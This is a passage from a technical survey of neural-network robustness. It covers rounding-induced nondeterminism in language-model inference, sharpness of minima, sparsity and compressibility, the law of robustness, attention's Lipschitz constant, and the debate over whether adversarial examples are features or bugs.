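The spread in accuracy looks large because there are only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the spread was between 0.8 and 1.6 points. Yuan and colleagues also sampled tokens at random according to the models' probabilities and averaged 64 answers to each AIME problem, which gave a spread across set-ups of less than one point. Rounding therefore seems to affect which problems a model solves in a particular run more than how many it solves on average.

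Switching to 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated the spread on AIME, but it takes about twice as much memory and time. Even at 32 bits, different chips can add numbers in different orders. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order for matrix multiplications, which then gave identical results on three generations of chip. The standard prompt for Llama 3.2 also caused a false alarm because it includes the date. When their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone altered the answers to up to 37.6 per cent of prompts.

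### Why one changed token matters so much

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same chips. Between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts gave different answers, depending on the model and the test. In one experiment, the median margin between the two highest-scoring tokens was about 0.00001 where the answers first diverged, and in 30 of 59 cases the two scores were exactly equal. In matching cases where the answers agreed, the median margin was 5.9. Rounding errors had built up through the layers to about the same extent in both groups, so whether they changed the answer depended on the margin.

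Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found the same pattern when they changed the batch size from 1 to 32 for a small model. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19 per cent), and in all 62 the margin had been below 0.05.

Even this low rate per token can affect many answers. If each token had an independent 0.19 per cent chance of changing, 43 per cent of 300-token answers and 85 per cent of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one change. This helps explain why reasoning models, which write the longest answers, vary most. Yuan and colleagues also found that these models' two most likely tokens often have nearly equal probabilities.

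After the first differing token, the two runs continue different texts, because the model reads its own output before choosing each new token. Choosing the highest-scoring token is discontinuous, like the sign function in Jonasson and colleagues' networks, so a difference in the last digit can change the word and everything after it. In the Feynman test, the answers gave two versions of a birthplace, and by the 1,000th token there were 80 different answers.

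A model's text can change without getting worse. Du and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to write short programs in both formats. Only 26.2 per cent of the pairs were identical, but in 97.6 per cent of them both programs passed their tests or both failed. On school mathematics problems, where one wrong step can spoil the answer, 19 per cent of the model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

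Widening the margins makes answers somewhat more stable. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model with a penalty on small margins, which reduced the share of answers that changed with batch size from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent. It also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

### Flat and sharp minima

Training moves the weights towards a minimum of the loss, where no small change reduces it further. The minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. For a small change δ to the weights w,

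L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where L is the loss and H, the Hessian, is the table of its second derivatives. H gives the curvature of the loss in every direction. Among changes of length ρ, the worst raises the loss by ½ρ² times the largest curvature, while a random one raises it on average by ½ρ² times the mean curvature.

A change to the weights can raise the loss far more in the worst direction than on average. Suppose a network has a million weights, and the curvature is 100 in ten perpendicular directions and 0.001 in all the others. The mean curvature is then about 0.002. By this formula, a change of length 1 raises the loss by 50 in the worst direction but by only 0.001 on average. GPTQ exploits this difference within each layer by putting most of the rounding error into flat directions. Super weights, by contrast, have far higher curvature than ordinary weights in Subramanian and colleagues'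 theoretical analysis.

Many researchers look for flat minima because they expect networks at those minima to do better on new data. The loss on new data has a slightly different shape, so its minimum is usually in a slightly different place. If the original minimum is flat, this small shift raises the loss less.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method from 2020, seeks flat minima by solving

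minimise over w [ the maximum over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ].

This method is adversarial training with an attack on the weights instead of the pixels. Each update first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and uses that gradient to adjust them. Each update needs two gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes about twice as much computation. As with attacks on images, a single step may miss the change that raises the loss most within that distance.

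### The rescaling objection

The measured sharpness of a minimum can change even when the network's function does not. Take a network with one weight in each of its two layers,

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x),

and train it on a single example, x = 1 with correct output 1, using the squared error as the loss. The weights w₁ = w₂ = 1 give zero loss, and so do w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both choices give the same output for every x. But the largest curvature at such a minimum is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 for the first choice and about 200 for the second.

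Raw sharpness therefore cannot by itself explain how a network behaves on new data or altered inputs, because we can make the sharpness as large as we like without changing that behavior. The same holds for larger ReLU networks, whose layers we can rescale in the same way.

Sharpness can still help us predict the effects of weight changes. Lowering w₂ by 0.05 reduces the output for x = 1 from 1 to 0.95 with the first set of weights, but to 0.5 with the second. A fault that shifts weights by a fixed amount is therefore more dangerous in the second network. If we instead lower w₂ by 5 per cent, the output is 0.95 in both. Rounding errors usually grow with the size of the weights, so a relative measure of sharpness suits them better than an absolute one.

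### The average and worst cases for weights

The worst case is far worse than the average one for changes to weights, as it is for changes to inputs. In a network with 7 billion weights, the square-root rule implies that a small, deliberately chosen change would be about 84,000 times as effective as a random one of the same length. The experiments on language models don't test that figure, but they show a very large gap between chosen and random changes.

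However, most of the evidence for tolerance comes from changes that do less harm than random ones would. GPTQ and SparseGPT choose changes that have little effect on the network's output on sample text, and pruning methods generally keep the weights that matter most. Round-to-nearest is closer to an average case because it ignores the effect on the output. At 4 bits, it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 11 points but had no measurable effect on Qwen3-30B's, so average-case tolerance also depends on the model.

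Removing a super weight shows that a change of that size can ruin a model, but a smaller change spread over many weights might also ruin it. Only a bound such as Evans and Tanner's can rule that out.

Removing a super weight damages the model's answers to almost any prompt, whereas an adversarial change to an image normally targets that image. When Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activations every time.

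Removing weights at random is very unlikely to reveal such a weakness. If we removed 7,000 of Llama-7B's weights this way, the chance that they included its super weight would be about one in a million.

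## Do sparsity, locality, width or smoothness supply robustness?

Sparsity, depth, width, size and particular kinds of layer can each make some networks more robust, but none of them prevents a network from being fragile. One might hope that networks with few weights cope better with altered inputs, because a language model can lose a fifth of its weights with almost no loss of accuracy. Researchers have had similar hopes for the other properties.

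### Sparse weights

A network has sparse weights if most of them are zero. (Compositional sparsity instead concerns how many variables each constituent function takes.) Deleting a weight removes a path by which an input change could reach the output, so sparsity ought to make a network less sensitive. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2018 theorem about deleting weights at random. The theorem's upper bound on the average steepness near an input falls as the share of deleted weights rises.

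Deleting weights can shrink the margin too. Suppose two linear classifiers take 100 inputs and answer "cat" when their score is above zero. One gives every input a weight of 0.1, and the other gives a single input a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. Both have a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to Euclidean distance. If every input value is 1, the dense classifier scores 10 and the sparse one scores 1, so fooling the dense classifier takes a change of Euclidean length 10, compared with 1 for the sparse one. If we measure a change by its largest coordinate instead, both need a change of 1.

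Feng and colleagues trained sparse versions of a WideResNet, an image network with 36.5 million weights, to resist attacks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.9 per cent with 10 per cent of the weights left and 45.6 per cent with 5 per cent left. Adding a penalty on large weights raised these figures to 54.1 and 53.5 per cent, reducing the gap between them from 4.3 percentage points to 0.6.

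Another of their tests, which used projected gradient descent, suggests that moderate sparsity can improve robustness. The robust accuracy of their method rose from 68.68 per cent with all the weights to 72.76 per cent with a tenth of them, while two rival pruning methods became less robust. In their main comparison, the same design reached only 57.63 per cent at that sparsity under the same type of attack, so the two tests probably used different settings.

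They attribute the drop at extreme sparsity to the condition number of the weight matrices, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. For example, the matrix diag(1, 0.01) has a condition number of 100 and maps the input (0, 1) to (0, 0.01). Adding 0.01 to the first coordinate of that input changes the input by 1 per cent and the output by 100 per cent. Heavy pruning can leave a matrix with a row or column of zeros, which makes the condition number infinite.

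This explanation seems incomplete. The matrix diag(1, 0) also has an infinite condition number, yet it never enlarges a change. Feng and colleagues prove that the condition number is at least L/(2‖W‖), where L is the local Lipschitz constant of the lead and ‖W‖ is the norm of the weights. They argue that the condition number must therefore rise as pruning shrinks ‖W‖. But their proof treats the network as a single matrix, for which L is at most 2‖W‖. The lower bound is therefore never above 1, and every matrix has a condition number of at least 1. The condition numbers did stay lower in their networks, but the penalty acts on the size of the weights, and smaller weights could have helped for other reasons.

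### Compressible layers

Deleting scattered weights often does little to speed up a network, so engineers also remove whole units or replace a weight matrix with one of lower rank. This works best when a few rows or directions already account for most of the matrix's magnitude. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks with this structure tend to be easier to attack.

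A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different perpendicular directions. The largest is the spectral norm, and the sum of their squares is the square of the Frobenius norm. Suppose a 100 by 100 matrix has Frobenius norm 10. If all 100 singular values are equal, each is 1. If only four are nonzero and they are equal, each is 5, and if only one is nonzero, it is 10. The Frobenius norm is the same in all three cases, but an attacker who knows the strongest direction can change the output ten times as much in the last case as in the first, using an input change of the same size.

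If k singular values dominate an h by h matrix, Barsbey and colleagues prove that

‖W‖ ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm and ‖W‖_F the Frobenius norm. The number ε is the share of the singular values' sum that lies outside the top k, and 1 − β is the smallest dominant value divided by the largest. With four equal directions, ε and β are zero and the bound is 25, five times the true value. A similar bound covers dominant rows and the largest-coordinate norm. To bound a whole network, they multiply the layers' bounds and correct for how well the strong directions of neighbouring layers line up.

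This bound is loose, but across networks with two hidden layers and weight matrices of various ranks, it correlated strongly with the measured increase in loss under attack (correlation 0.947).

Barsbey and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly. They trained a network with 400 hidden units on MNIST, holding the Frobenius norm fixed while a penalty concentrated the weight in fewer directions. As they strengthened the penalty, accuracy under attack fell steeply. The attacks lined up more closely with the dominant directions and changed the hidden values by a larger fraction of their original size.

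The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks, in image transformers, and in a CLIP model that the researchers had only fine-tuned with a sparsity penalty. Adversarial training made the networks more robust overall, but the compressible ones were still less robust than the others. The weakness also carried over to new tasks. When the researchers froze the layers of a network trained on CIFAR-100 and trained a new last layer on CIFAR-10, more compressible layers again gave lower robustness.

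Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, which are single changes that fool a network on many images. Scaling up all the weights made a network easier to fool with changes tailored to each image, but not with universal ones. The difference probably arises because a dominant direction in a layer is the same for every image.

These results are compatible with the gains Feng and colleagues report from moderate sparsity. A penalty that encourages sparsity usually also shrinks the weights, which helps robustness. Barsbey and colleagues removed this benefit in many of their experiments by controlling the size of the weights. When they used an ordinary penalty on rows, the effects of smaller weights and sparsity competed, and robustness eventually fell.

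### Depth, width and initialisation

In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measure how far small random changes to the input move the output of a ReLU network. They multiply the network's slope at an input by a random perturbation, then average the size of the result over inputs, perturbations and starting weights. A lower average means a more robust network. Their main theorem covers lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values.

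For a network with L layers, m units in each hidden layer, d inputs and o outputs, the score for perturbations of length up to 1 is at most a constant times

( √(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d) ) · γ^(L−2),

where γ depends on the initialisation. He initialisation has γ = 1. LeCun initialisation, an older method, gives the weights half the variance and has γ = 1/√2, or about 0.71.

With LeCun initialisation, the factor γ^(L−2) is 16 times smaller for ten layers than for two, so depth lowers the bound. With He initialisation, the factor is 1 at every depth, and the powers of L make the bound grow with depth unless the network is wide enough for the exponential to cancel them. Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two to ten layers and saw both trends, with deeper networks more sensitive under He initialisation and less sensitive under LeCun initialisation.

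The advantage of LeCun initialisation is smaller than it looks. These networks have no offsets, so multiplying all the weights by √2 changes no label. Before training, a LeCun network therefore gives the same labels as the He network made from the same random draw, and is just as easy to fool. Its output moves less only because its scores are smaller. Any real advantage must come from training, but Zhu and colleagues point out that deep LeCun networks are hard to train because the signal shrinks at every layer.

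As width grows, the bound rises and then falls. Taken literally, the formula's first term peaks at a width of m = L³/2, which is 500 units for a ten-layer network, and then shrinks toward zero. In experiments with 16 to 16,384 units per layer, sensitivity also rose and then fell with width at every depth tested. Two earlier analyses had concluded that extra width makes networks less robust when they are trained lazily, meaning that their weights barely move. For networks whose weights move a long way during training, Zhu and colleagues prove that width helps only in the case of two-layer networks early in training.

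All these results concern random perturbations, so a low score does not rule out adversarial examples.

### The law of robustness

There is a better argument for making networks large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a model with too few parameters cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Suppose that there are n training examples with d inputs each, and that the labels contain random noise of variance σ². A model whose average squared error on these examples is at most σ² − ε has memorised some of the noise. If it has p parameters, its Lipschitz constant is then very likely to be at least of order

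(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Fitting n examples normally takes only about n parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

The theorem assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that the model changes gradually as the parameters change. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. The theorem also allows data made up of several groups that each satisfy isoperimetry.

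The proof is simplest for a perfect fit to random labels of −1 and 1. A function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before the data are drawn, cannot equal 1 on a large share of the inputs and −1 on another large share, because by isoperimetry one of these sets has probability at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance that the function matches all n labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This chance is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/p).

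For a training set the size of CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. If we ignore the constants and set ε/σ to 1, a model with 1.5 million parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10. With 15 million parameters the minimum is about 3.2, and with 154 million it is about 1. Halving the minimum requires four times as many parameters.

Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel counts suggest. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that the 60,000 digits in MNIST have between 15 and 150 effective dimensions, so a robust network would need roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose sharply from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 per cent at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion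 parameters for ImageNet, more than the billion weights in even Wang and colleagues' network.

The law is also evidence against sparsity as a source of robustness. If only s of the parameters are non-zero, s replaces p in the formula, apart from a logarithmic factor, so keeping a tenth of the weights raises the minimum about threefold. Depth makes little difference as long as the product of the layers' spectral norms is not enormous. The law still applies to a small network trained to imitate a large one, but not if training stops before the model fits the noise.

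Under these assumptions, robustness requires enough parameters, but having enough does not guarantee it. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters can give a robust fit by placing a smooth bump on each training point, with height equal to the point's label. On a high-dimensional sphere the points are usually at least 1 apart, so the bumps can slope gently. If we narrow every bump to a radius of 0.001, the function still fits the labels with the same number of parameters, but for labels of −1 and 1 its Lipschitz constant is at least 1,000.

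*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and gets a minimum Lipschitz constant of order √(n/p), where n is the number of training examples and p the number of parameters. For 50,000 examples and 1.5 million parameters this is only about 0.18, so the need for a very large model depends heavily on how the data are distributed. The paper also proves a minimum of order n^(1/d), where d is the dimension of the data, which holds however many parameters the model has. This is about 1.004 if d is the pixel count of CIFAR-10, but would be about 2.1 if the data had only 15 dimensions.

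A small Lipschitz constant does not ensure low error under attack on new data either. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared error on the training set, under attacks of length up to ρ, is at most (√(ordinary training error) + Lρ)², where L is the Lipschitz constant. If the ordinary training error is 0.01, L is 1 and ρ is 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.04. But if the noise in the labels has variance 0.25, the error on new data is at least 0.25 for any model. A model that has memorised noise can therefore look far more robust on its training examples than it will on new ones.

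### Local filters

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the image, so changing one pixel affects only a few units in the next layer. If we measure changes by their largest coordinate, a layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit. With weights of magnitude at most 0.1, a filter with three inputs has a constant of at most 0.3, whereas a unit with 1,000 inputs could reach 100.

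But filters can have large weights. Suppose every pixel in a row has brightness 1, and we alternately add and subtract 0.0001 along the row. A blurring filter with weights (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) keeps the overall brightness at 1 and shrinks the alternating pattern to a third of its size. A sharpening filter with weights (−1, 3, −1) also keeps the overall brightness at 1 but multiplies the pattern by 5. Five layers of sharpening increase the pattern from 0.0001 to about 0.31, while five layers of blurring reduce it to almost nothing.

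Evidence from trained and random networks doesn't support relying on locality either. In AlexNet, four of the five convolutional layers had higher Lipschitz bounds than any of the fully connected layers. Jonasson and colleagues' networks of three-bit majority filters were noise sensitive whenever the filter moved two or more positions at a time.

### Residual layers

A residual layer uses a skip connection to compute x + f(x) instead of f(x). Luo and colleagues give the rule that the Lipschitz constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants. A residual layer's constant is therefore at most 1 + c, where c is the constant of f. If c is below 1, the distance between two outputs is also at least 1 − c times the distance between their inputs.

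Keeping c small makes each layer nearly harmless, but the effects can still build up. Let f(x) = (0.1x₁, −0.1x₂), for which c = 0.1. Each residual layer then enlarges the first coordinate by 10 per cent and shrinks the second by the same percentage. After 50 layers, a change in x₁ has grown 117-fold, while a difference in x₂ has shrunk to 0.5 per cent of its original size. If x₂ separates the classes and the last layer adds the two coordinates, a tiny change in x₁ can outweigh the difference between classes.

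### Attention

Attention lets each token in a text draw on the others. Each token enters the layer as a list of numbers. The layer scores every pair of tokens by multiplying their lists together entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the corresponding weighted average of the tokens. (A real layer also multiplies the lists by learned matrices.)

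Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, even though it is smooth, with derivatives of every order. This is because attention multiplies its inputs together, and the slope of a product grows with the size of the numbers being multiplied. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax on its own has a Lipschitz constant of only ½.

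If three tokens are the single numbers 0, 10 and −10, the first token's scores are all 0, so it gives every token a weight of ⅓, and its output is their average, 0. If we change the first token to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, 1 and −1. The token with value 10 then gets most of the weight, and the output rises to about 5.8. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, the same small change moves the output from 0 to almost 100.

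For N tokens, the slope at zero is the variance of the tokens plus 1/N. This is 67 in the first example and about 6,667 in the second, and we can make it as large as we like by spreading the tokens further apart.

*On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) shows that limiting the range of the inputs keeps the Lipschitz constant finite. Real networks have such limits, because pixel values have a fixed range and a language model takes its starting vectors from a fixed vocabulary. But a finite constant can still be large, since the slope was 67 for tokens no larger than 10.

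Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that scores pairs of tokens by the distance between them. With an extra restriction on the learned matrices, this version has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. When changes are measured by Euclidean length, their upper bound on this constant still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as √N·log N. For 1,000 tokens of 64 numbers each, the bound is about 74 times a factor that depends on the weights.

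### The same layers with different weights

Adversarial training can make a network much more robust without changing its design. We can also build a robust network and a fragile one by hand with the same structure.

Suppose that a picture consists of two brightness values, and that cats are (0.9, 0.51) and dogs are (0.1, 0.49). Each network has ten layers of two ReLU units without offsets, followed by the scores

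cat = h₁ and dog = 1 − h₁,

where h₁ is the first number to leave the tenth layer. In the robust network, every weight matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leave the picture unchanged, so h₁ is the first brightness value. The fragile network is identical except that its first matrix has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). This swaps the two values, so h₁ is the second one.

Both networks classify every cat and dog correctly. The robust network misclassifies a cat as a dog only if we lower the first brightness value by more than 0.4, while the fragile network does so if we lower the second value by just over 0.01. The networks differ just as much in their sensitivity to weight changes. For a cat, the smallest change to the first layer's weights that produces a tie has length 0.39 in the robust network and 0.0097 in the fragile one.

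The two networks have the same depth, width, connections and number of zero weights. All their weight matrices preserve the length of every vector, so every matrix has a Lipschitz constant and a condition number of 1. The networks differ only in the position of two 1s in the first matrix, which determines whether the network uses a feature that separates the classes widely or one that barely separates them. An architecture that forces every layer to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 would allow either network.

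## If robust networks exist, why does training not find them?

Even if an architecture can represent a robust classifier, training may not produce one. Training lowers the loss on a set of examples, and very different networks can reach the same loss. The robust and fragile ten-layer networks above both label every cat and dog correctly. The fragile network has smaller margins, but larger weights in its last layer would make up for that, and the two networks would then have the same loss.

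### A network too small to be stable

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) constructs classification problems for which a stable and accurate ReLU network exists, but every accurate network of a size fixed in advance is unstable.

In their construction, the correct label depends only on the first input. As that input falls towards zero, the label alternates between 0 and 1 in ever narrower stripes. In the data, the second input is 0 for points labelled 0 and a tiny number δ for points labelled 1. A small network can therefore label all the data correctly by dividing the second input by δ. It will also label new points from the same source correctly, but changing the second input by δ makes it wrong.

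No training method can avoid this with a network of that size. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its answer can switch only a limited number of times along a line. With one hidden layer of ten units, the limit is 11. Once the second input no longer reveals the label, the network would have to follow hundreds of stripes, which takes more switches than it can make. Bastounis and colleagues prove that a single tiny change to at most two of the inputs then causes errors at several known data points.

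The theorem has demanding assumptions. The source of the data depends on how small we want the harmful change to be. The number of data points must also exceed a constant times

[(N₁ + 1) · … · (N_{L−1} + 1)]^(3/2),

where the N's are the widths of the hidden layers. For two hidden layers of 1,000 units, this is a constant times a billion points. The stable network has to grow with the data, and the distance within which the theorem guarantees its stability shrinks with the fourth power of the number of points.

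The theorem is about what a network of a given size can represent, although Bastounis and colleagues present it as a failure of deep learning to find stable networks, because engineers normally fix a network's size before training it. The theorem does not apply to networks that are large enough for the data, and we still have to ask which of those networks training will produce.

Their second theorem is about finding a network. For any algorithm that can read the training inputs only to finite precision, there are training sets for which a network with the lowest possible loss exists, but the algorithm fails to compute that network's outputs almost half the time. These training sets are worst cases, so the theorem does not explain why ordinary image classifiers are fragile.

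### Fragile patterns that predict the label

*Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks are fragile because they learn patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input.

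Both brightness values in the cat-and-dog pictures separate the classes, but the first differs by 0.8 between cats and dogs and the second by only 0.02. Suppose we rescale each value so that cats score 1 and dogs −1, and let an attacker change the original values by up to 0.02. A cat's first score stays at 0.95 or above, but its second can fall to −1, the score for a dog. Ordinary training does not discourage the use of the second feature, because it predicts the label perfectly on unaltered pictures.

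To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always taking the next class in the list.
3. They changed the image slightly so that the network put it in the target class. On CIFAR-10, the change had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5.
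4. They gave the altered image the target class as its label. An image that still looked like a dog might now carry the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these images only, and tested it on normal images with their correct labels.

The table shows the accuracies that Ilyas and colleagues measured on normal test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
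| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the visible objects there are always paired with the wrong label. A network that learned to label anything that looks like a dog as a cat would misclassify normal dogs. The accuracy must come from the faint changes, so those changes contain patterns that also occur in normal images of the target class.

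This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If separate networks learn the same fragile patterns, a change that reverses one of these patterns will fool all the networks. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered images, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those images.

In another experiment, they tried to remove the fragile patterns. They adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations in an adversarially trained network as a chosen training image. Ordinary training on the resulting images gave a network with some robustness. But when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, they found a robust accuracy of only 2.0 per cent for changes of up to 8/255, compared with 61.6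 per cent for adversarial training. They conclude that the adjusted images still contain fragile patterns.

### The replies

The online journal Distill published several comments on the paper. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) examined whether the altered images might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features of the target class. Such traces could explain a small part of the accuracy when the target classes were random. They are a less likely explanation when a rule set the target class, because the robust features in those images point strongly to the wrong answer.

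Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. The method searches for a change that fools one network while ten others, trained the same way from different random starting weights, still give the correct answer. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, it fooled the chosen network 98.6 per cent of the time and a newly trained one 0.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the chosen network 99.6 per cent of the time and the new one 52.1 per cent.

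Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with both kinds of change. A network trained on the ordinary adversarial examples classified 23.7 per cent of normal images correctly. A network trained on the non-transferring ones classified 2.5 per cent correctly and gave the next class in the list 75.9 per cent of the time, because it had learned to associate the visible objects with their wrong labels.

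Nakkiran also produced a fragile network from data with no fragile patterns. The images were all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel and one label in ten wrong. If black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But a ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the 10,000 labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so it became fragile by memorising the wrong labels. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness describes the same loss of robustness from fitting noise.

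In a reply published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the bugs would not be enough. They also noted that the changes that failed to transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing, as their account predicts.

Crawford and colleagues have since tried to measure how common each kind is. For every network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different starting weights and checked how far the copies' average output moved when given the altered image. If it barely moved, they called the example a bug. If it moved as much as it does between two normal images of different classes, they took the change to have altered features that all the copies use.

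On ordinary networks, many of the weakest successful attacks were bugs, while stronger ones mostly altered shared features. The bugs were also easy to undo. A random flip, crop, small rotation and colour shift returned 85.7 per cent of the non-transferring examples to their correct label, but left 95.1 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples with the wrong label. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for flat minima, protected networks mainly against bugs.

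This measure has a weakness, because copies with the same design and training data could share a mistake unrelated to any useful pattern. The mislabelling experiment is better evidence for useful patterns, since a shared mistake would not help a new network classify normal images.

### Small weights and averaged features

Even if the data contain robust features, gradient descent may combine them into a fragile one. Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, had studied what happens when training continues after a ReLU network already fits its data. With the usual losses for classification, the weights keep growing, but their relative sizes settle down. In the limit, they satisfy the standard first-order conditions for solving this problem:

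minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ is the list of all the weights and offsets and N is the network's output. Training therefore tends towards networks that fit the data with small weights. For a linear classifier, this also puts the boundary as far as possible from the data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that for networks with two layers it can do the opposite.

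Take 100 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions, each of length 100 and all at right angles to one another. Half have the label 1 and half −1. One way to fit them is to give each example x_j its own hidden unit,

max(0, 2x_j·x/10,000 − 1),

and add or subtract that unit's output according to the label. At each training input, only its own unit is on. A change shorter than 50 can neither switch that unit off nor switch another on, so it cannot alter the answer.

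The other way uses only two hidden units. The first sums x_j·x/10,000 over the positive examples, the second sums it over the negative ones, and the network subtracts the second from the first. This also gives exactly 1 or −1 at every training input. But an attacker can move a positive input slightly away from all 50 positive examples and slightly towards all 50 negative ones. The effects add up, so a change of length just over 10 reverses the answer.

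The fragile network can have much smaller weights. With each unit scaled to minimize ½‖θ‖², the total is about 0.14 for the fragile network and about 100 for the robust one. Most of the robust network's total comes from the offsets that keep its units off for other inputs.

Vardi and colleagues' theorem covers two-layer networks of any width and with any starting weights, provided that gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, fits the data. For m nearly perpendicular training examples in d dimensions, an input change of order √(d/m) fools the trained network, although another network would withstand changes of order √d. The same change, with its sign reversed for negative examples, works on every training example and on every two-layer network that this training could produce. The theorem's main limitation is that it requires fewer examples than dimensions.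 In experiments with larger data sets, the same change still fooled the networks on almost every example.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, remove this limit on the number of examples by assuming that the data form clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. They prove that the trained network classifies new inputs accurately but is fragile on them, even if it has far more weights than it needs.

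*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps. Each hidden unit's weights approach a multiple of the average of one class's cluster centres, as in the two-unit network above. The proof fixes the second layer and requires at least on the order of k¹⁰ dimensions for k clusters, or about ten billion for ten clusters. However, the same averaging appeared in an experiment with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions.

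More detailed labels solved the problem in this setting. Li and colleagues proved that a network trained to name the cluster, not just the class, learns each centre separately and becomes about as robust as possible. In experiments, they trained one ResNet18 to separate odd digits from even ones and another to name all ten digits. The second was better at telling odd from even under attack. They found the same on CIFAR-10 with its classes sorted into two groups.

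Averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already learn all ten labels and projected gradient descent still fools them almost every time. Each class may contain many kinds of image, such as cats seen from the front and from the side, but nobody has shown that averaging over these makes large networks fragile.

The bias also depends on the architecture. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) replace ReLU with a polynomial version and show that gradient flow then learns the separate centres and produces a robust network. Shallow networks with this change were also much more robust on real data.

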